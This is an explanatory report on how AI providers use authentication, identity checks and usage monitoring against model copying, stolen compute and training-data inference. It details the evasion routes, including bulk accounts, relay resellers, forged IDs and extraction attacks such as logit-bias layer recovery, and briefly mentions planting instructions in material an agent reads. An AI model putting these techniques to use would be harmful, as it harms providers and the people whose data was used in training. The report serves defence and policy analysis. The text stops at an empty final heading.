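# API authentication and usage monitoring as defences against model copying, stolen compute and training-data inference

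## What are these controls, and which attacks are they meant to limit?

Many of the strongest AI models run only on their developers' servers. Customers use them through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), a web address that other programs can send requests to. The customer's program sends text and receives the model's answer, and the provider charges by the token, a fragment of a word. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay on the provider's servers.

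Attackers can exploit a model through its API even if the provider keeps the weights private. A customer who collects enough answers can train a rival model on them. A thief who gains access to someone's account can run up that person's bill. Someone who queries the model many times can sometimes work out whose records were in the training data. Providers respond with authentication (checking that a request carries a valid credential), identity verification (tying an account to a real person or organisation) and query monitoring (logging and analysing requests to find breaches of the usage policy). The usage policy is the provider's rules on who may use the model and for what.

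### One request, from key to review

Suppose a travel firm's website shows short summaries of hotel reviews. When a new review arrives, the firm's software sends it to a hosted model with an instruction to summarise it. The request includes an API key, a long random string that the provider issued when the firm opened its account.

The provider's server looks up the key before anything else. RAND's *Access Controls* separates three acts that people often confuse: identification (claiming to be someone), authentication (verifying the claim) and authorisation (granting or denying what the user asks for). The provider can see the key, the network address and the time, and can refuse a request if the key is missing, unknown or cancelled. From this check alone, it can't tell whether the key is being used by the travel firm, a former employee or a stranger who found it in carelessly published code.

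The next step is authorisation, in which the provider checks which models and optional features the account may use and whether it has any credit left. The provider can refuse a request for a model outside the firm's plan, and it still doesn't need to read the hotel review to do so.

Next, the provider applies rate limits. It adds the request to the account's total for the minute or the day and, if the total is too high, returns an error until the counter resets. At this point the provider knows the length of the incoming text but not the length of the answer, because the model hasn't written it yet, although the provider can set a maximum.

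The model processes the text only at this point. It may decline to answer, and filters around it may block a harmful question or answer. But the model normally handles one conversation at a time, without access to the account's other fifty thousand requests, and a request to summarise a hotel review looks the same whether the summary is for a website or a competitor's training set.

The usage log records each request's input and output, the account that made it and the number of tokens used, but it does not block requests. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) recommends also logging the intermediate steps and tool use. It adds that logging can deter people who want to stay unnoticed.

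In policy review, software and sometimes staff search the log for patterns across many requests, and perhaps many accounts, that break the usage policy. The provider has the most information at this stage and can slow or close an account or question its owner, but it can't take back answers it has already sent. Real systems merge or reorder some of these steps, and some of the review can run while the model is still writing. Even so, the provider has very little information when the early checks could stop a request, and often gets more only after the answer has been sent.

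### The control as MITRE defines it

MITRE is an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Its guide to securing AI systems, *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), describes ATLAS as a living knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against such systems, built from real attacks and realistic demonstrations. ATLAS also lists mitigations, and the most relevant here is AML.M0019, "Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production".

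Under MITRE's definition of these controls, last revised in July 2026, providers should "require users to verify their identities before accessing a production model." They should also require authentication at API endpoints, and monitor queries to enforce usage policies and prevent misuse. The definition therefore combines three controls, which are verifying the user's identity, checking the API key and monitoring behaviour. Each can fail separately. For example, a provider may authenticate every request correctly without knowing who its customers are.

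MITRE lists 20 techniques and sub-techniques against the control:

| What the attacker is doing | Entries in ATLAS |
|---|---|
| Copying the model or drawing private information out of it | Creating a proxy model; exfiltration through the inference API; discovering model outputs |
| Getting or misusing access | API access itself; opening new accounts; using valid accounts; replaying authentication material, with a separate entry for access tokens |
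| Exhausting the service or its budget | Denial of service; cost harvesting; spamming with junk data |
| Preparing or testing attacks on the model's behaviour | Active scanning; verifying an attack; crafting adversarial data, with a separate entry for black-box optimisation; prompt injection |
| Learning the hidden set-up, or using the service as a channel for malware | Discovering system information, with separate entries for delimiters and the system prompt; abuse of an AI service's API |

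The list has grown since an older version, preserved on the third-party site PromptRiskDB, which had 11 techniques. Four of the nine additions concern accounts and credentials. They cover new accounts, valid accounts, and the two entries on replayed material. These additions seem a sensible correction, since the older list mostly covered attackers who lacked access, and in practice attackers often have it. MITRE notes that adversaries may use legitimate API access, which for a commercial model can mean signing up and paying.

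MITRE's ATLAS list is good evidence of what defenders intend these controls to do but little evidence of how well they work, because each entry comes with a sentence of reasoning and no measurement. MITRE says access controls "can reduce" an attacker's ability to build an accurate proxy model, and that they "can limit API access and prevent cost harvesting". The second claim is much stronger, but MITRE offers no more support for it. The list also names the broad technique of exfiltration through the API without naming its three sub-techniques (copying a model, testing for membership in the training data, and inverting the model), although MITRE lists all three under its separate control on query limits.

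Two similar controls are easy to confuse with this one. AML.M0005 covers models and data at rest in the provider's own storage, and limits who inside the company can open the model registry or read the training data. Google has a parallel control that asks developers to minimise internal access to models, weights and datasets. Someone who steals the weights file can run the model without querying the provider, so no check on the path of the travel firm's request would catch the theft. Securing the provider's storage, in turn, doesn't stop a customer from copying the model using its answers.

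AML.M0004 covers usage limits. MITRE advises setting them per user, key, organisation or device, and combining short-term caps on rate and bursts with longer-term quotas. These limits depend on authentication, because a provider has to know which account made a request before it can count the request towards that account's limit. MITRE warns that they may not protect against attacks that need few requests, or that run against an offline model.

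### Copying a model from its answers

Model extraction means reproducing a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers to queries. The attacker sends many inputs, stores the answers, and trains a separate model to give similar answers.

The stored questions and the target model's answers make up the proxy dataset. The attacker trains the copy on this dataset using their own computers, where the provider has nothing to monitor. MITRE describes the same procedure under two headings because people copy models for different reasons. Some want to stop paying per query or to take the intellectual property, while others want a stand-in for practising attacks against the original.

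Most copying of language models uses distillation, a training method in which one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely and legitimately distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Distillation becomes extraction when the teacher belongs to someone else who hasn't agreed to it. The provider is therefore trying to detect the user's purpose, which is rarely clear from the text of a single request.

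How much the student learns from each answer depends on what the API returns. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of those probabilities. For example, if each city is one token, the teacher might continue "The capital of Australia is" with a probability of 0.90 for Canberra, 0.07 for Sydney and 0.01 for Melbourne. The natural logarithms are about −0.11, −2.66 and −4.61. Log-probabilities are convenient in software because adding them across the tokens of an answer gives the log-probability of the whole answer.

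If the API returns only the word "Canberra", training pushes down a single quantity, −log *s*(Canberra), where *s* is the probability that the student assigns. If it returns the scores too, training can push down

−[0.90 log *s*(Canberra) + 0.07 log *s*(Sydney) + 0.01 log *s*(Melbourne) + …]

and the student picks up, from the same query, that Sydney is the tempting mistake and Melbourne a less tempting one. This is why some providers withhold the scores or return only those of a few leading candidates. For predictive models, such as those that classify images or score loan applications, MITRE has a mitigation of its own for this, which recommends withholding confidence scores or reducing their precision.

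A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. For example, a model asked to split a restaurant bill among five people, two of whom didn't drink, may first write out who owes what for the wine and then give the totals. A student model that sees this working can imitate the method instead of having to find it from the totals alone. Providers therefore often hide the trace or show a summary. The hidden text still takes computing to produce, so it still adds to costs.

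### Inferring what was in the training data

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. It works because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. The attacker submits the record and checks whether the model's confidence is higher than it would be for a similar record outside the training data. Hogan Lovells' *Model inversion and membership inference* relays a hypothetical from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office in which an attacker with access to a predictive model built on hospital records, and some personal information from elsewhere, might infer that a particular person had visited that hospital. This would reveal private information about the person even if the attacker recovered none of their medical record.

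In attribute inference, an attacker who knows part of someone's record uses a model trained on that record to deduce a missing fact. For example, a neighbour might know your age, your job and what you pay for life insurance, and have access to the insurer's pricing model. The neighbour could enter your details once as a smoker and once as a non-smoker, and see which version gives your actual premium. Such a guess would rely partly on general patterns that also apply to people whose records the insurer never used, so it is hard to say how much the training data itself has leaked.

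In model inversion, the attacker uses the model's outputs to rebuild training data, or something that resembles it. A police sketch artist works in a similar way, changing the drawing until the witness grows more certain, and the finished face resembles the suspect without copying a photograph of him. Definitions differ on how close the result has to be. The entry *Model inversion* gives both MITRE's definition, reconstructing training data by exploiting confidence scores, and that of NIST, the US standards institute, in which inversion produces a typical member of a class and not the original record. MITRE's fuller definition also includes recovering sensitive features, which overlaps with attribute inference. The terms may change again, since NIST (2026) released a new draft taxonomy on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December.

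### Making someone else pay

Cost harvesting, in the broad sense, means making a victim pay for computing. An attacker can use the victim's access without permission to get computing for themselves, or send requests designed to be expensive without wanting the results. MITRE separates the two by motive, calling the first resource hijacking and only the second cost harvesting.

MITRE divides deliberate waste of compute into sending many ordinary queries, sending a few very demanding ones, and manipulating agents into doing needless work. Demanding queries include those with very long inputs, very long outputs or problems that require a lot of reasoning, and MITRE thinks they may be harder to detect and block than many ordinary queries. An attacker who targets an agent may never contact the provider, because instructions planted in material the agent reads can set off a chain of tool calls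 at the owner's expense.

The victim is often a business that sits between the provider and the end user. If the travel firm adds a chatbot to its website, every visitor's question reaches the provider under the firm's own key. The key and account are genuine, so authentication succeeds even when a visitor is abusive. The firm has to tell abusive visitors from legitimate ones, and it may not have asked them to log in.

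### Why one control bites differently on each abuse

The abuses leave very different amounts of evidence in usage records. Copying usually takes many queries, because the student model needs many examples. Testing whether one record was in the training data may take very few. Cost harvesting shows up in token use and spending, and the number of requests can hardly matter.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider limits each account to 1,000 requests a day. Someone who wants 100,000 answers for a proxy dataset needs 100 days, or one day and 100 accounts, so the cap slows copying but gives the copier a reason to open more accounts. Someone who sends five requests to test whether a hospital record was in the training data uses only 0.5% of the daily allowance. If output costs $10 per million tokens, a thousand answers of 200 tokens cost $2, while a thousand answers of 50,000 tokens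 cost $500, yet both count as 1,000 requests. A cap on tokens or spending would distinguish between them, but it would do no more than the request cap to prevent the hospital record test.

The division isn't strict. Some membership tests rely on a shadow model, which the attacker trains to learn how a model behaves on records that were and weren't in its training data. MITRE notes that attackers can build one by replicating the target through its API. That requires the same bulk querying as model copying, so it may show up in the same logs. An attacker who builds the shadow model from other data sends the provider only the few queries needed for the final test.

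Monitoring also works better against some of these attacks than others. Evidence of model copying is found in the volume and pattern of requests from one account, or from many accounts taken together. A stolen key may cause a sudden change in usage, such as a travel firm spending fifty times its usual amount at three in the morning. Training-data inference may involve only a few queries about one person's record, which may look no different from ordinary use in the logs.

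## What does checking a user's identity achieve, and how is it got round?

A ban or daily limit applies to an account, so it restrains a person only if they can't easily open another. Providers check identity largely to make the second account harder to get than the first. A check also gives the provider a name, which helps it turn the same customer away later.

The checks range from almost nothing to a long application, and providers often stack them:

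| Level | What it ties to the account | Cost to an honest user | Cost to someone opening many accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare API key | Whoever holds the key | Almost none | Almost none |
| Email and phone | An inbox and a number that worked once | A minute or two | Cents per account in some countries, dollars in others |
| Payment card | A means of payment and usually a billing address | A card that the provider accepts | A supply of cards, whether bought, borrowed or stolen |
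| Identity document and selfie | A named person who took part in the check | A valid document, a few minutes and some privacy | A willing person or a convincing forgery for each account |
| Verified organisation | A registered company and someone entitled to act for it | Paperwork and a review that may end in refusal | A company for each account, newly formed or borrowed |
| Vetted access programme | A stated purpose that the provider has reviewed | An application and a wait | A believable cover story for each application |

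The cost of getting round a phone check is the easiest to estimate, because sellers of fake accounts advertise openly. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a text-message verification cost an average of $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan in the year to July 2025. These averages cover many kinds of website, and a purchased verification doesn't always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big supplier and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from virtual phone numbers, which platforms have learned to spot.

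An account can also cost less than the phone number used to verify it, since one number may verify several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculate the saving in *Identity Amortization*. If a SIM card costs *K* and supports *m* accounts, and each account has further costs *c*, such as an email address, then *g* accounts cost *K*⌈*g*/*m*⌉ + *gc*, where the brackets mean rounding up, instead of *g*(*K* + *c*) with one SIM card per account. At 2013–14 prices for Google accounts, sixty accounts cost $8.74 if the buyer pays for a separate verification code each time, but $5.38 if the buyer verifies five accounts with each $0.42 SIM card.

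In the same model, if the price of a single code rises by a cent, the honest user pays a cent more and the bulk buyer, who uses SIM cards, pays no more. If the provider instead allows only three accounts per number, the bulk buyer loses the whole saving from reusing SIM cards, while an honest user with one account pays nothing extra. The prices are old, but for any credential that people can share, a cap on reuse probably still hurts the bulk buyer more than a higher price does.

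Identity documents are harder to share, because the provider can compare a live selfie with the photograph and refuse to accept the same person twice. An attacker then needs forgeries or real people, and Qian (2026) describes both in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. AI tools can produce documents and faces good enough to pass some remote checks, and recruiters travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to find people who will complete the check themselves. Qian's account of the recruiting is based on informal conversations and desk research, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is. The closest available price is from the black market around Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes to confirm that each person signs up only once. Scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold there for under $30.

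Vetted programmes often offer cheaper or less restricted access, which gives people more reason to lie to get in, even though these programmes ought to be the hardest to enter dishonestly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) names educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations as the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has since tightened verification for all of them.

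### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ask for

OpenAI announced its organisation check in April 2025. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* that organisations would need someone's government-issued ID to use certain future models. A contributor to OpenAI's developer forum then tried an unverified account and confirmed that it could not use the latest reasoning models (*My API key test Null because I can’t validate org*).

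OpenAI's current rules, set out in *API Organization Verification*, go further. The company may require business verification, identity verification or both before it gives access to particular products, features, models or programmes. A business gives its legal name, its address and a description of how it uses or plans to use OpenAI's services, and OpenAI may check its documents against official company or tax records. An individual shows an original physical document and, if asked, takes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which is a sharing cap of one in Maleki and colleagues' model. Anyone who tries to verify more may lose access.

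An applicant who fails OpenAI's identity check keeps the access they already had. The check therefore protects OpenAI's newest or most sensitive offerings, and someone copying an older model may never have to take it. Honest applicants can also fail. In the forum thread *Requesting Staff Assistance*, an applicant's verification locked after a language mismatch in the document scan, and they learned that OpenAI's system didn't allow a second attempt.

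According to Qian, Anthropic started asking selected users for a photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a rollout for "a few use cases" and prompts that can also appear during routine integrity checks. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Someone verifying an organisation supplies its registration number as well as their own ID.

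These checks also help Anthropic enforce its regional restrictions. It doesn't offer commercial access in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and since September 2025 it has refused any entity more than 50% owned by companies based in unsupported regions. A passport is poor evidence of ownership, because it can show that an account holder in Singapore is a real person but not who is paying them.

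Google says it limits how many accounts can be created with one phone number, but Maleki and colleagues note that it doesn't publish the limit. An attacker can discover such a limit by trial, so keeping it secret helps only for a while.

Many customers never sign up with the model's developer. They reach the model through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, or through an aggregator, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. The cloud company or aggregator takes the payment and knows who the customer is, so the developer depends on its identity checks. Anthropic found networks of fraudulent accounts that spread their traffic across its own API and third-party clouds. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns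 Against U.S. AI Companies*. It warns that some aggregators automatically obscure information about their users, and that copiers switch to another route when a provider blocks one. The agencies want developers, clouds and aggregators to compare records.

### What 5,000 accounts cost

How much an identity check hinders a copier depends on how many accounts the copier needs. A campaign of *N* queries needs *N*/(*qL*) accounts if each account can send *q* queries a day without standing out and lasts *L* days before a ban.

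Suppose a copier needs to send ten million queries, and each account can send 500 a day for four days before the provider bans it. At 2,000 queries per account, the copier needs 5,000 accounts, which cost $25,000 at $5 each. If a stricter identity check raises the price to $50 per account, the total rises to $250,000.

The extra $225,000 matters less when the queries cost more. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's list price for GPT-5 as $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At 500 tokens in and 1,000 out, each query costs just over a cent and ten million cost $106,250. The stricter check then raises the total from about $131,000 to $356,000. But a copier who wants worked answers of 10,000 tokens would pay about $1 million for the same number of queries, and the stricter check would add only 22% to the total. Long answers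 with the reasoning written out are often the most useful for training, so the check adds the smallest percentage to the cost of some of the most valuable copying.

Phone verification adds little to an attacker's costs. At the US average of $0.26, verifying 5,000 accounts costs $1,300. Free credit can also offset the price of an account. Qian reports that resellers register in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 of free credit, and a $5 account that comes with $5 of credit is in effect free.

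An identity check that raises the price of an account adds much more to a copier's costs when the provider bans accounts quickly. If monitoring catches each account after one day instead of four, the copier needs 20,000 accounts, which cost $100,000 at $5 each and $1 million at $50. Higher query limits for verified users can reduce the copier's costs. If a provider lets each verified business send 50,000 queries a day and accounts last four days, the copier needs only 50 accounts, which cost $25,000 even at $500 each.

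The three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 give a rough check on these assumptions. They produced over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, about a third of the 2,000 assumed above. At that rate, ten million queries would take 15,000 accounts, and raising the price per account from $5 to $50 would add $675,000. The average may be misleading, however, because some of these accounts also carried other people's traffic, and the account owners could spread the cost over all of it.

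The hospital record test needs only one account, so this arithmetic does not help defend against it. A $50 check is a small expense, though it may still deter someone who does not want to give their name.

### The resale market

Few copiers need to open thousands of accounts themselves, because they can rent access through a relay, a service that forwards other people's requests to a provider through its own accounts. Chinese developers call these services transfer stations, a term the US agencies have adopted. The customer changes one address in their software, pays in yuan through Alipay or WeChat, and doesn't need a foreign phone number or card.

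Qian describes a supply chain in which most participants handle only one or two steps. Some merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, others supply phone numbers and payment cards, and the relay operator pools the accounts and replaces them as the provider closes them. Customers include students, professors, software companies and hobbyists as well as AI laboratories. Qian argues that the White House and Anthropic misunderstood the market when they described proxies as tools that the laboratories had designed for copying models. If Qian is right, closing every account that a laboratory uses would leave most of the market intact.

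Anthropic found that one of these networks ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a February 2026 letter to a US House committee in which OpenAI complained that Chinese companies used "networks of unauthorised resellers" to evade its controls.

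Transfer stations commonly charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, and Qian puts the usual discount at 70–90%. Okta, which sells identity software, gives the same range for discounts on subscriptions in *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026). At those discounts, the ten million short queries priced above would cost about $11,000 to $32,000, including the accounts.

Resellers can charge low prices partly because they get their access cheaply. A subscription has a flat price, so an operator can buy one $200 plan and divide its allowance among several customers, who together use far more than $200 of computing at API prices. The US agencies report that Chinese AI companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk for their own use and share them across teams of developers. Resellers also sell other people's unused quota and exploit educational and corporate discounts. Willison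 (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, adds that they use free trials, stolen cards and unprotected customer-support chatbots.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that turn the free use offered by chat websites and apps into an API for other programs. Of these projects, 93% began in 2026. The researchers traced 1,588 routes from the projects to 64 AI services. On 304 routes, the software could choose or rotate between accounts, so each new account added another free allowance. Of the 62 services whose terms they could examine, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved. One project, Chipotlai Max, sends coding questions through the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle. Users need no account or ID, and the restaurant's arrangement with its AI supplier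 covers the cost.

### Do relays deliver the model they advertise?

Customers can't see where a relay sends their requests, so its operator can also save money by answering with a cheaper model. Zhang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", relays that sell access in restricted regions without documenting where it comes from. They found 17 of these services used across 187 academic papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, so researchers avoiding a company's identity check had often sent their data to people they couldn't identify.

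The team then tested 24 endpoints, each a particular model as sold by one of three popular services, between September and December 2025. They used fingerprinting, which involves sending a fixed set of questions and comparing the style of the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed. In a trial on endpoints running known models, the method wrongly flagged genuine ones 3% of the time, so error alone is unlikely to explain so many failures. One service charged OpenAI's full price for GPT-5 and returned answers that resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

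A matching fingerprint didn't guarantee the same quality. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical exam questions through the official API but about 37% through each of the three relays, even though the fingerprints matched. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money.

Relays are somewhat more reliable for more recent models. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they picked 25 questions that it usually got right and cheaper models tended to miss. They asked each question five times and compared the relay's accuracy with the official API's. Accuracy differed clearly on at least one model for seven of the ten relays that undercut official prices, and for two of the ten that charged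 the same or more. The worst relay answered 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, while the official API answered all of them correctly.

The evidence that cheap relays cheat and expensive ones don't is weak. The gap between the two price groups could have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.07), and Zhang and colleagues found no relation between a relay's price and its loss of accuracy. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag. A clean result doesn't prove much either, because a relay that swapped a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra answers for those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna would be flagged only 4% of the time. The sample also left out relays without an English interface, which make up much of the transfer-station trade.

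The discount may be smaller than it appears. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. Wu and colleagues could compare charges with account balances at six services, and one of these billed customers for the extra tokens.

All this makes relays a risky source for a copier, who may pay for a frontier model's answers but receive and train on a small model's. The US agencies report that the companies they accuse already check the quality of the answers they collect, to detect providers' countermeasures. These checks would probably also catch crude substitutions.

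### Why a relay passes the check

Even together, identity verification and authentication only link a request to the account holder, who may not have written it. Suppose a relay recruits 100 people to open one account each, using a genuine passport and selfie, and the relay then sells access to 10,000 customers. The provider can name every account holder without knowing who any of the customers are. A stricter passport check would make no difference, because the passports are genuine. The travel firm's chatbot works the same way, except that the firm has its provider's permission.

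Network addresses don't help much, because the provider sees the relay's address, not the customer's. When the provider bans an account, the relay sends the customer's next request through another, and the customer may not notice. Qian reports that suppliers can set up a new proxy within hours. The recruit whose passport opened the banned account may be unable to verify again with that provider, but can still verify with its competitors, since each company enforces its own limit.

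Verification does make it harder for a relay to get accounts. If one person can hold only one account, an operator who wants 20,000 accounts needs 20,000 people or very good forgeries, whereas a box of SIM cards would have been enough before. The operator will then send more traffic through each account, which makes the account look less like one person's. The US agencies advise providers to watch for this by comparing an account's usage with its subscription and looking for new accounts that run at their maximum from the start.

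A relay operator can also supply data to people copying a model without running a copying campaign itself. It can keep every question and answer it relays, including long coding sessions in which the customer has corrected the model's mistakes. Several Chinese developers told Qian that operators use cheap tokens only to attract customers and make their profit from these logs. Nobody has confirmed how widely operators sell the logs, though collections of Claude Opus 4.6 reasoning of unclear origin circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. A laboratory that buys such logs gets a proxy dataset made from thousands of people's ordinary work without querying the provider itself.

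## How many queries does it take to copy a model, and what does the copy gain?

The cost of accounts and tokens depends on how many answers a copier needs. Three can be enough for a very small model. A language model may take millions, and the copy will imitate only some of the model's skills.

### Solving for a simple model

Logistic regression is a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The model multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total into a probability *p*. If *w* stands for the weights, *x* for the features and *b* for the constant, then

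log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*

Someone who sends an input and receives *p* knows everything in this equation except *w* and *b*. A model with *d* features has *d* weights and one constant, so *d* + 1 queries give enough equations to find them all, as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

Suppose a lender's model has two features, income and debt, each on a scale where 0 is the average. The copier sends three queries:

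| Income, debt | Returned *p* | log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.2689 | −1.00 | *b* = −1.00 |
| 1, 0 | 0.4502 | −0.20 | *w*₁ + *b* = −0.20 |
| 0, 1 | 0.0759 | −2.50 | *w*₂ + *b* = −2.50 |

The first row gives the constant. Subtracting it from the other two gives weights of 0.80 for income and −1.50 for debt. The copier can now calculate that an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1 would get a probability of about 0.475, and never needs to pay the lender for another prediction.

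Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method on models they had trained on public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 on Google's platform at the time. The copies agreed with the originals on every input the team tested. The team also copied two of its own logistic regression models, hosted under its own accounts on Amazon's live service, one with 650 queries in 70 seconds and the other with 1,485 queries in about two and a half minutes. The number of queries needed did not depend on how much data a model was trained on, so a larger training set gave no extra protection.

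Rounding the probabilities protects the model only a little. If the lender returned 0.27, 0.45 and 0.08, the copier would calculate weights of 0.79 and −1.45, which are close to the real ones. Returning only "approve" or "decline" protects it much more. All three probabilities in the table are below one half, so all three queries would return "decline", and the copier would have to search for the incomes and debts at which the answer changes. Tramèr and colleagues found that copying from labels alone took up to 100 times as many queries. Even that may not protect a small model. Their regressions with more than two possible outcomes took 260 queries on average to copy. A hundred times that is 26,000 queries, which would take one account 26 days at a limit of 1,000 a day.

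### Training a substitute

Querying a neural network also gives the copier equations, but no simple formula solves them. Instead, the copier guesses the parameters and adjusts them until the copy gives the same answers as the original, which is how people normally train neural networks. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a small network with 2,225 parameters. With 1,112 queries, their copy agreed with the original on 98.17% of the test data, and with ten times as many, it agreed on 99.96%. A copier who can tolerate a few mistakes therefore needs only a tenth of the queries.

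A copier can also train a substitute model of their own choosing on the proxy dataset, without trying to recover the original's parameters or needing to know what kind of model it is. Papernot and colleagues (2017) built up the proxy dataset from a small set of starting inputs, then used the substitute to design inputs that would also fool the original. Orekondy and colleagues (2019) trained working copies of image classifiers by querying the originals with unrelated pictures, which showed that the inputs don't have to resemble the original's training data. The number of queries depends on how varied the inputs are and how many errors the copier will accept, rather than following a rule like *d* + 1.

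A copy can also save queries in a later attack. Tramèr and colleagues considered a face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. Earlier researchers had needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one recognisable face, so all 40 would take around 800,000. Tramèr's team copied the model with 41,216 queries and reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy on their own computers, where the provider could not count the attempts.

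### What output scores revealed about commercial language models

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes accuracy, which means doing as well as the original on some kind of task, from fidelity, which means giving the same output on every input. Substitute training usually aims for accuracy. Carlini's team aimed for fidelity and achieved it for one layer of several commercial models.

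At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers called the hidden state, where *h* is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, *W*, to give one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while the open LLaMA models have hidden widths of 4,096 to 8,192.

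An attacker can work out the width from this mismatch. For example, a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens calculates all five scores for each query from just two numbers. Once an attacker has the scores from two different queries, they can write the scores from any third query as a mixture of the first two. With a real model, the attacker collects lists of scores until every new list is a mixture of earlier ones, and the number of independent lists is then *h*. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues got 2,047. They were out by one or less on four of the five other open models they tried. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where they measured 757 instead of 768, and further analysis showed that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

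Commercial APIs didn't return the full list of scores. Many returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens, and also let customers apply a logit bias, which raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens, for example to stop a chatbot from mentioning a competitor. The researchers used the two features together to reconstruct the full list. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layer of two of its older models, ada (width 1,024) and babbage (width 2,048), for under $20. They spent under $200 to find the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000.

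The attack recovered only the last layer's weights, which are a small part of the model, and only as *W* multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix, so it didn't produce a working copy. But a model's width is a clue to its total size, which developers often keep secret, and nobody had previously extracted exact parameters from a commercial language model of this kind.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the researchers warned them, making the attack either impossible or more expensive. The attack was cheap when a customer could use logit bias and log-probabilities together, so one obvious defence is to refuse requests that combine them. This is a form of access control, because the provider authorises an account to receive only some outputs, just as it authorises the account to use only some models. A copier can avoid a daily limit by opening more accounts, but extra accounts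 don't help if the API doesn't return scores.

### Learning from the text alone

A provider can withhold scores but has to return the text, because customers pay for it. Copying all of a large model's parameters through queries is impractical. Tramèr's multi-outcome regressions took about one query per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 billion parameters would take 100 billion queries, roughly 6,000 times the 16 million exchanges in the three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026. Copiers of language models therefore settle for matching the model's accuracy, usually on the skills they most want.

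Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, analyses those campaigns in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He points out that distillation originally meant matching the teacher's whole probability distribution, which commercial APIs don't reveal. What people now call distillation is closer to training on synthetic data, meaning examples written by a model.

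Anthropic attributed the three campaigns to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Moonshot had 3.4 million exchanges and MiniMax had 13 million. Lambert calculates that the two companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset had 20 billion, so this was enough to improve a model noticeably. At $10 per million output tokens, OpenAI's list price for GPT-5, 400 billion tokens would have cost only $4 million. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to less than 4 billion tokens on the same assumption, and Lambert expects them to have had a negligible effect on its next model.

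The number of tokens is a crude guide to their value, though. Lambert reports that researchers have often found that a particular teacher's answers made the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict, so working out how to use the data in a training programme is itself a research problem. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, describes distillation as a way to transfer capabilities to a smaller model with minimal loss of performance.

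Copiers can query a model for tasks and grades as well as for answers to imitate. Both are used in reinforcement learning, where the student model attempts tasks itself and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. Anthropic reports that copiers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for this kind of training, and that DeepSeek had it grade answers against a marking scheme. A grade may be only a few tokens long, so a campaign that collects grades could be more useful than its token count suggests.

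### What does a reasoning trace add?

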